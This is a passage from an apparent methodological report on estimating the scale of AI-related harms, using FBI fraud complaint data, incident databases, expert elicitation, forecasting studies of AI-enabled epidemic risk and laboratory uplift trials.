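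Developers can see what people typed, so their misuse reports can establish that a model was involved. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. However, ransom demands don't measure what victims lost, and developers report only the misuse they catch and choose to publish. Companies in general rarely disclose incidents voluntarily. The companies involved had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to US securities filings.

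Usage statistics are more helpful for estimating frequency. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. The model might help or harm these people, and the estimate doesn't show how many it harmed.

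Police and regulators record crimes and data breaches whether or not AI played a part, and they often record the financial losses. For AI-enabled fraud, the most useful official source is the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the centre began tagging complaints that mention AI.

### From complaints to a yearly loss

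To turn these complaints into an estimate, a team must first define what counts as one event. Here, an event is a 2025 complaint that mentions AI and that the FBI classed as one of six kinds of fraud. The headline total of 22,364 AI-related complaints and $893 million in losses is broader because it includes harassment, data breaches and other crimes. The types listed in the FBI's tables add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, so thousands of complaints have no listed type.

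| Type of fraud | Complaints mentioning AI | Reported loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0m | $145,000 |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6m | $18,000 |
| Romance | 626 | $19.0m | $30,000 |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5m | $34,000 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | $27,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | $224,000 |
| All six | 6,642 | $720.4m | $108,000 |

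The annual frequency is 6,642 and the average loss is $108,000, which gives an expected reported loss of $720 million a year.

The team also needs to know how the losses spread around that average, but the FBI doesn't publish individual losses. It does report that complaints involving cryptocurrency had an average loss of $62,604, and that 10.2% of them had losses above $100,000. About 74% of the money in AI-related complaints also involved cryptocurrency, so the losses in those complaints may have a similar spread. Analysts often model losses with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Two such distributions fit both figures, one with a median loss of about $7,100 and the other about $57,000. The lower median is more believable, because many complaints involve little or no loss. Extortion complaints, for instance, average less than $1,400.

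The distribution with the lower median has a spread of σ ≈ 2.09 on the logarithmic scale. If AI-enabled fraud has the same spread:

median loss = average loss × e^(−σ²/2) = $108,000 × 0.113 ≈ $12,000

About one loss in six is then above $100,000, and one in a hundred is above $1.6 million.

Everything so far except the shape of the curve comes from official figures, but the attribution to AI is much less certain. The FBI's tag means only that the complaint mentions AI. A complaint from someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" platform could be tagged even if no AI system helped to deceive them, while one from someone who unknowingly chatted with a language model would not be. The FBI concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Tagged losses are 4.5% of the $15.9 billion in total reported losses from these six frauds, and the true share could be several times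 higher.

Many victims never complain to the FBI. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), on the blog beSpacific, summarises the Consumer Federation of America's attempt to correct for this. The federation estimates that online crime cost $148.2 billion in 2025, about seven times the reported losses, and that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion. The AI-enabled fraud estimate is also about seven times the FBI's figure, so it appears to include any errors in how complaints were tagged as AI-enabled.

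A developer deciding what to train wants to know how much loss its own model added. Calculating this requires two more numbers. Nobody has measured them, so the table uses invented values.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints per year | 6,642 | Official count |
| Average reported loss | $108,000 | Official figure |
| Actual loss per reported dollar | 7 | Estimate for online crime in general |
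| Share of the loss that would not have happened without AI | 10% | Guess |
| Share of that loss involving this developer's model | 20% | Guess |
| Loss added by the model | About $100m a year | Product of the above |

If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the answer lies between about $11 million and $900 million. This range leaves out AI-enabled frauds that nobody tagged. The developer could narrow the last guess by looking for scams in its own logs, and uplift studies can help narrow the one before it.

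Official figures work less well for ransomware. The FBI lists 16 AI-related ransomware complaints in 2025, with total losses of $0. Its ransomware figures normally leave out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, and some victims report no amount. A team that took the $0 figure literally would give AI-enabled ransomware no weight.

### What AI Harmonics measures

*AI Harmonics* ranks harms without putting a number on severity. It uses 816 expert annotations of incidents in AIAAIC, each linking a kind of harm to a group of people affected. The severity ranking applies to these groups rather than the incidents. In the paper's illustrative order, artists and content creators rank lowest at 1, businesses are at 3, users at 6, vulnerable groups at 7, government at 8 and the general public at 9.

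The paper defines its index as the area under a curve, but the formula reduces to something simpler:

index = (average rank of the affected groups − ½) ÷ number of ranks

The index would be 8.5 ÷ 9, or 0.94, if every recorded victim of a harm belonged to the general public, and 0.06 if they were all artists. Political and economic harm scores highest at 0.85, physical harm scores 0.73, and financial and business harm scores lowest at 0.51.

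The score of 0.85 therefore shows that the recorded victims of political and economic harm were mostly the general public and public bodies, not how badly anyone was hurt. A business that loses $100 counts the same as one that goes bankrupt, and a misleading advert shown to the general public counts for more than the death of a child. Averaging the ranks also treats every step between levels as equal, although the paper presents the index as needing only the order of the levels. Average severity levels have the same problem.

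The paper reports that the ranking is stable. Up to five random swaps of neighbouring groups hardly changed it, and randomly deleting 80% of the annotations left the highest and lowest categories in place. But if users can put the groups in any order, the score for political and economic harm can range from 0.13 to 0.86. Random deletion is also a weak test, because real records are incomplete for systematic reasons.

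The ranking also changes with the data or the index used. Giudici and colleagues applied the AI Harmonics index to MIT's severity ratings, which do describe incidents. For direct harm, malicious content came first at 0.36, financial harm scored 0.31, physical harm scored 0.27, and environmental harm came last at 0.25. The researchers' own concentration indices put environmental harm first and malicious content last, because almost every incident has the lowest environmental rating. MIT has found only one incident with direct environmental damage above the negligible level.

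A team can use AI Harmonics to see which groups a harm tends to affect if it is willing to defend its own ranking of those groups, but it can't get severity weights from the index.

### Why counts mislead

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that someone records

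Suppose use of chatbots triples in a year, recorded incidents double, and reporting habits stay the same. Harm per use has fallen by a third, although a chart of incidents would look alarming. Incident databases don't record how much people use each system, so a count that rises along with adoption is weak evidence that models are becoming more dangerous. Developers have better data on use than anyone else and could calculate incidents per use for their own products.

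Mengesha and colleagues tested their approach on self-harm by asking in how many conversations per year a chatbot had encouraged a US user seeking support to self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 described individual people, three described safety tests, and three were composite reports, one of them based on user statistics from OpenAI. Together the 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. The composite reports probably account for most of these, so the huge rise from 2024 mostly reflects a change in what people published. Mengesha and colleagues suggest giving no estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

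News coverage favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English. The rules for collecting incidents can distort a ranking even more. The *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 6,639 incidents, of which 6,297 are software security advisories and 342 are news-based reports of harm from AIAAIC. Security would top any ranking of these incidents by count, because the software industry publishes advisories systematically and nobody does the same for discrimination or deepfakes. One way to detect this problem is to remove one source and see whether the ranking changes.

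Duplicates inflate the count for stories that stay in the news. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days, and acknowledges that its system will probably misclassify later articles as a separate event. A death that leads to a lawsuit and then a trial could therefore appear three times. Entries that name the same company and product are worth checking by hand for duplicates.

Incident records miss harm that victims keep private. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, and it warns that shame and fear often stop victims from reporting. People under 20 made 11,316 of these submissions and reported losses of $1.3 million, or about $115 per submission. The submission count and the losses both understate the harm, because many victims never report and the losses exclude the distress of those who do. If an anonymous survey finds far more victims than the official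 record, the record is missing private harm.

Slow and diffuse harms rarely produce an event that anyone can record. MIT's tracker leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as job losses, which helps explain why socioeconomic and environmental harms make up only 24 of the 1,498 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar gap in company filings, where companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. When a harm has no identifiable victim or date, a very low count may reflect missing records.

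Changes in method can also look like changes in harm. The OECD switched to language models for classifying events in November 2024 and is still relabelling older ones, so a jump at that date may reflect the new method rather than more harm. The FBI had no AI tag before 2025, so its figures can't yet show a trend. New laws will be of limited help because, according to Mengesha and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports only of catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, and don't require anyone to publish the reports.

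### When nothing has happened yet

For the worst harms, the record may contain no events at all. Suppose a kind of disaster has not happened in 20 years, and that its probability p was the same every year. The chance of 20 clean years in a row is (1 − p)^20. To find the highest risk compatible with the record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

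The clean record is therefore compatible with any annual risk up to about 14%, and it is little help in distinguishing between risks much smaller than that.

| True annual risk | Chance of 20 years without an event |
|---|---|
| 14% | 5% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 0.1% | 98% |

If a team considers annual risks of 1% and 0.1% equally likely, 20 years without an event should shift those probabilities only from 50% each to 45% and 55%. Ruling out a 1% annual risk at 95% confidence would take about 300 such years.

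The calculation also overstates how informative the record is, because it assumes a constant risk, and the risk from AI has changed over time. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years without an incident since then are compatible with an annual risk of up to 53%. Earlier years help estimate the baseline risk, but they provide little evidence about what people can do with today's models.

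An annual risk of 14% for the $100 billion epidemic in the first section's invented example would mean an expected loss of $14 billion a year, instead of the $10 million assumed there. The $720 million of reported AI-related fraud is far below the first figure and far above the second. A team can't tell from a clean record which figure is closer to the truth, so it has to use expert judgement and scenario models, which build up the probability from its parts.

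## Asking experts for probabilities

People who work with pathogens, or who have often been right about rare events, may be able to narrow down how likely a kind of disaster is even if it has never happened. Expert elicitation gets probabilities from them by a method others can inspect and repeat. Asking colleagues informally tends to give the most weight to whoever sounds surest, but *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* cites research showing that more confident people are no more accurate on average.

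### Running an elicitation

Most formal procedures are versions of the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to research published in 1963. Experts answer privately, read the rest of the panel's anonymised answers, and answer again. Nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public, and anyone who misunderstood the question can correct their answer. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between the rounds. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes the steps in detail.

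The guide recommends a diverse panel rather than an eminent one, because earlier research in conservation science found that nobody could tell beforehand which experts would be reliable. For AI-enabled fraud, a team might invite bank investigators, a researcher who interviews victims, an engineer who knows what current models can do, and a few people with good forecasting records.

The panel needs a question whose answer somebody could eventually look up. "How likely is AI to cause serious biological harm?" is a bad question because two experts who agree about the world could still answer it differently. "Will a human-caused epidemic kill more than 100,000 people in 2028?" is much better. For common harms, the guide suggests asking for frequencies, which people find less ambiguous than percentages. For example, a team could ask how many of 1,000 pensioners who receive an AI-written investment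 scam in 2027 will send money.

In structured protocols, experts also answer only questions of fact. Deciding how many defrauded pensioners count for as much as one death is a value judgement, and expertise in fraud doesn't entitle anyone to make it for everyone else. The team has to make that judgement separately and publish it.

To estimate a quantity, each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. On the scam question, someone might answer 1, 20, 5 and 80%. The extremes come first so that experts think of reasons for unusual outcomes before they make a best guess. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results, so if an expert gives many ranges with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should contain the true value. For the chance of a single event, the expert gives only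 a lowest, highest and best estimate, because asking people how confident they are in a probability is confusing.

A small pilot study shows how much can go wrong when experts estimate probabilities. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with a model's help, describing the model by the hardest task it could solve on a hacking benchmark. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance without a model at 25%. The experts raised it to 30–35% for the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

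Of the 20 people invited, only seven answered every question. The researchers threw out two experts' responses after learning that they had misread the question, and the remaining experts still disagreed widely. Everyone also started from the same figure, 25%. Hemming and colleagues suggest withholding background figures until after the first round because people anchor on the numbers they see. If the 25% was wrong, the later figures probably are too.

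Elicitation also takes a lot of experts' time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a ransomware model with ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, which requires 50 sets of estimates from each expert. Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. At that rate, each expert would need about three days for one kind of attack. They also allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for a panel to answer 20 to 30 questions. A team with a few months before a release would have to start almost at once. It should instead run elicitations between releases and use the panel's time for the few numbers that could change a decision.

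### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3% and the mean is 2.3%, so choosing between them changes the expected harm by a factor of almost eight. The expert who said 10% accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the mean. If the team thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct figure to multiply by severity. If it suspects that expert misread the question, the median is safer. Reporting both takes no extra work, and readers can see from a large gap that the panel is split.

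A team can also give more weight to experts who have been accurate before. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes measuring that accuracy with "seed" questions from the same field, to which the team knows the answers or soon will. A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

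Studies have found that weighting experts by their past accuracy improves estimates of quantities. Measuring an expert's skill at judging the probability of events takes far more seed questions (questions with known answers), and is nearly impossible for rare events. If one expert gives an epidemic a 0.1% chance this year and another gives it 1%, and no epidemic happens, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001. Both scores are almost perfect, although one estimate is ten times the other. Hanea and colleagues tried substitutes for a track record, such as the quality of an expert's reasoning and willingness to change their mind. Most of the resulting methods beat the plain mean or median, but most performed about equally well.

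### What 272 experts thought about 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study by Saeri and colleagues that used the five-level rubric, is a much larger elicitation. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts in 37 countries from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed every round. For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 points among the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Between rounds, they saw other participants' written reasons and histograms of the panel's answers.

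They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no new safeguards aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Average level (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe in five years (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
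|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The order within this list means very little, because the averages differ by at most 0.05 of a level and even the intervals for weapons and false information overlap. Those intervals show roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that such experts as a group worry too much or too little.

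The percentages may be too high. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation, because catastrophes are likely to be correlated and nobody asked the experts about the combined risk. They also say the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", which is a reason for developers to be careful about multiplying any of these percentages by a dollar figure.

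The ranking also depends on how the study assigned experts to risks. Each expert rated only fields they claimed to know, so every risk had its own panel, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People often specialise in a risk because it worries them. If weapons specialists are gloomier than fraud specialists, weapons will rank above fraud even if the two groups would agree after reading the same evidence. The researchers invited 826 experts, either directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 20% of them took part. Other participants volunteered. Only nine participants said they worked for a leading AI company.

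The experts may also have been answering different questions. One of them asked in a written comment whether to rate all the harm involving AI or only the difference from a world without it. The severity scale doesn't specify. The expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that more of them die waiting for a transplant. Whether the formula "caused" those deaths depends on whether the patients would otherwise have had a better test or no test.

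#### Mitigation and tractability

Average severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 of a level for all 24 risks under pragmatic mitigations. The chance of catastrophe fell most for risks where it started high, and it fell by more than half for competition between developers. It stayed above 10% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

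The size of each fall is a poor measure of what safety work can achieve, because Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk is. They deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic mitigations" short, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies. A risk that starts at 21% can also fall further than one that starts at 12%. The scenario covers everything that governments and companies might do. A month of safety training at one company would be a small part of that, and would hardly affect power centralisation or competition between developers.

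#### Severity and "top concerns"

Each expert also chose up to three of the 24 risks as the most concerning, whether or not they worked on those risks. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8% of experts), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Competition between developers, which tied for the highest severity, was not among the five most common choices.

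The largest mismatch the researchers point out is for overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots. It ranked 20th by severity but eighth among top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked risks that were prominent in their minds, or that they cared about something the rubric doesn't capture. The second explanation is quite plausible, since the rubric has no column for psychological harm. A developer who relied on the severity ranking alone would give vulnerable users low priority. The "top concerns" list can't replace that ranking, because it doesn't separate likelihood from severity, but a big gap between the two is a good reason to recheck the severity scale.

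### The yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic

Probability estimates are easier to interpret when the question is narrower. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained a specified capability.

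The median expert's starting estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers. The median was 1.25% in another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights private and protected the models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), and major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

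To compare these yearly figures with the five-year figures from the 272-expert study, assume that the risk is the same in each of the five years:

five-year risk = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^5

| Scenario | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% | 6.1% |
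| The same, with both safeguards | 0.4% | 2.0% |

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase, but the estimate combines action by AI companies with a legal duty on DNA suppliers, so a developer can't attribute the whole reduction to its own safety training. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% also isn't a clean measure of uplift. Forecasters who learn that AI has matched the virologists also learn that AI is progressing quickly in general, and may raise their forecasts partly for that reason.

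Most participants expected the virology result only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had reached that level by April 2025. Taken at face value, the survey implies a risk of 1.5% a year rather than 0.3%. But when the institute later surveyed a different group of 77 people about human-caused outbreaks in 2028, the median was again 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second group may have been less worried. It is also possible that people overestimate how much news will change their minds, which would make "what if" forecasts an unreliable guide to severity weights.

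#### Why one panel gave 21% and another 7%

The 272-expert study put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21% over five years. The figures of 1.5% to 7.3% are for a different event, the epidemic.

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Human-caused epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Causes covered | Cyberattacks and all kinds of weapons, using AI | Human-caused epidemics, with or without AI |
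| Threshold | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or equivalent harm | Over 100,000 deaths |
| Period | Five years, all harm added together | One year |
| Figure reported | Mean | Median |

Although the epidemic has the lower threshold for deaths, almost every other difference should make the weapons category more likely. It includes many more ways for things to go wrong, and a financial loss alone can qualify. Global cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year on the estimate used earlier. If AI played a part in 4% of that, the losses would reach $100 billion within five years without any single dramatic attack. An expert who counted all of that damage could call a catastrophe nearly certain, but one who counted only the damage AI adds might call it unlikely. The 21% may be an average of both kinds of answer. The mean is also more sensitive than the median to a few very high probabilities.

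The definition of an event can by itself greatly change the probability experts give. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments that set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths produced probability estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. A severity calculation that uses a published probability should therefore keep the same definition of the event and use a severity that matches it.

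### A test against a laboratory trial

No one can yet score the forecasts for 2028, but researchers have scored forecasts by the same kind of people on a related question. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. All 77 predicted the outcome of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. The forecasts are medians of the predicted share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

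| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters came closest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, even though virologists know far more about the work. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, though the survey can't show that.

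This is weaker evidence for forecasters than it looks. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although the ordering held in more than 75% of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues ran. The trial's success rates are imprecise, because only about nine of its 153 novices succeeded. A developer also cares more about how much AI raises the success rate than about the rate itself, and the group that predicted the novices' success rate most accurately was not the most accurate about this uplift. Going by the medians, virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by a third and superforecasters expected AI to double it. All the groups expected AI to help, but the success rate didn't rise in the trial.

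Learning the trial's result did little to change people's estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents gave new probabilities for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's result best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

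That small change seems fairly consistent with the forecasters' other answers, so it may not be stubbornness. Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a repeat of the trial with newer models found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. The median outbreak forecast rose to 0.7%, so the forecasters thought a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would only about double the risk. An attacker also has to want to cause an epidemic, obtain materials, finish a much longer process and avoid being caught. By the same ratio, finding that AI-assisted novices succeed 5% of the time rather than 27% should have roughly halved the estimate, which fell by a third.

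### When experts and forecasters disagree

Domain experts know which steps in an attack are difficult and which are merely tedious. Saeri and colleagues chose experts because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that generalists lack. The case for forecasters is that they are practiced at putting numbers on uncertain events and are less inclined than domain experts to give high probabilities to extreme outcomes. Saeri and colleagues concede that their panel may therefore be less well calibrated.

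The best evidence on the two groups comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about threats to humanity. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the superforecasters generally saw less risk of biological catastrophe than the biorisk experts did. The exception was natural pathogens, where the medians were close, at 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for experts. So the groups roughly agreed about the kind of pandemic that has happened before, and disagreed more about kinds with little or no historical record.

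By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse on AI progress. Across four benchmarks, they had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while the experts had given 24.6%. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, but a developer who relied on the superforecasters would have been less prepared than one who relied on the experts.

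The tournament's results also make it hard to settle the argument by trusting whoever has been right so far, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks. Combining forecasts did improve accuracy, with the median forecast about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

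A developer faced with two conflicting panels should therefore first check that they answered the same question, with the same event, period and baseline. If they did, the developer should then check whether the disagreement affects the decision. In the outbreak survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters initially gave a probability of 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more. Suppose that such an outbreak costs $1 trillion and, as a pure guess, that a tenth of the risk comes from one developer's model. For comparison, the previous section roughly estimated that one developer's model adds $100 million a year in AI-enabled fraud.

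| Forecast | Yearly chance of an outbreak | Harm added by the model | Compared with fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.005% | $5 million | A twentieth |
| Median | 0.3% | $300 million | Three times |
| 75th percentile | 1% | $1 billion | Ten times |

Here the ranking depends on whether the team believes the experts or the forecasters, and averaging their estimates would hide that. The team should keep both estimates and ask each group to break its number into steps, such as how many people would try, how many would succeed, and how far a resulting outbreak would spread. The two groups may agree on most of these. If they differ mainly on how much a model helps a novice, an uplift study can test that directly, but testing the model won't settle a disagreement about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

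It also makes sense to use each group for what it does best. Domain experts can list the steps and say which ones a model might make easier, and forecasters can then put probabilities on the whole sequence. Neither group has a good record of predicting AI capabilities, so the team should measure them directly and consult both groups again when capabilities change.

If the disagreement remains by the release date, the team should plan for the higher estimate in categories where an error could kill huge numbers of people, because it can loosen an overly strict refusal policy in the next update but can't reverse an epidemic. It should first record what result would persuade it to lower the estimate, as Parry and colleagues had their forecasters do for hypothetical future trials. Otherwise the team will probably keep the higher estimate whatever the evidence shows.

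## Measuring how much AI adds with uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task, a number that experts and forecasters otherwise have to guess. Researchers usually decide at random who gets the model, because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or determined than people who don't.

Researchers can report uplift as a difference or a ratio, and the choice can make the same result look larger or smaller. If AI raises a success rate from 5% to 17%, the gain is 12 percentage points, but the rate is 3.4 times as high and the odds (successes per failure) are 3.9 times as high. Companies also use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which proposes standards for these studies, notes that OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next,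 a comparison that involves no human participants.

### Choosing the participants, the comparison and the task

Participants should resemble the people the developer is worried about. Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights ran a study of weapons planning, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Its biology groups included only people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Complete beginners may gain less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that people with basic university training can ask a model more precise questions and better judge its answers.

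The comparison group can normally use the internet. This used to provide a baseline without AI, but search engines now show AI-written answers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn that participants may also use a chatbot after hours or share notes with people in the other group. All of this makes the groups more alike, so the study will tend to understate uplift. Researchers can also give the comparison group an older or rival model, but then they measure only what the new model adds beyond that one.

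Researchers can't let participants carry out a real attack, so they need a task that stands in for it. They can set exam questions, have experts grade a written plan, or ask people to do safe laboratory work that takes similar skills. Exam questions are cheapest but least like a real attack, and a plan that impresses a grader might still fail in practice. McCaslin and colleagues also note that good incentives may dramatically change how well people perform, and a real attacker is presumably more motivated than a participant paid by the hour.

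Researchers also have to decide whether to remove the model's safeguards. Testing without them shows what an attacker could do after getting around them, while testing with them shows what the released product adds. Ideally, a developer would run both tests, because the difference between the results shows how much the safeguards reduce the uplift.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial whose result forecasters overestimated. Of the 153 novices, 77 had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in addition to the internet, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They were given goals but no instructions for five tasks that together model the work of producing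 a virus.

Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production were the core tasks of the workflow. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost identical.

The AI group did better on some other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Molecular cloning went less well, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some participants may have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo of their work. However, those who used the models more did no better at cell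 culture.

So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. They had not planned this analysis, which makes it weaker evidence. The 1.42 estimate is still the best number in the paper for estimating severity, because it uses far more of the data than a comparison of four finishers with five.

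### Why "not significant" does not mean zero

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least that large. A small trial can easily miss a real effect. For the core tasks, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. That interval includes the ratio of 2.1 that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial, based on success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

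According to the study's own calculation, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

A developer should therefore use the pooled estimate of uplift with its whole interval, rather than entering zero because a trial found no significant difference. The upper end of that interval also makes a fivefold gain unlikely for novices doing a typical laboratory task with mid-2025 models.

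Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that statistical tests make no sense for uplift studies. After testing a protocol with volunteers, they concluded that researchers should instead describe how AI changes what people do. Such descriptions can help a developer decide which steps to guard, but a team comparing biological harm with fraud still needs a numerical estimate, even a rough one.

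A developer doesn't have to wait for proof of uplift before acting. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop weapons. But applying that standard to every category of harm would make models refuse many legitimate requests.

### Novices working at a computer

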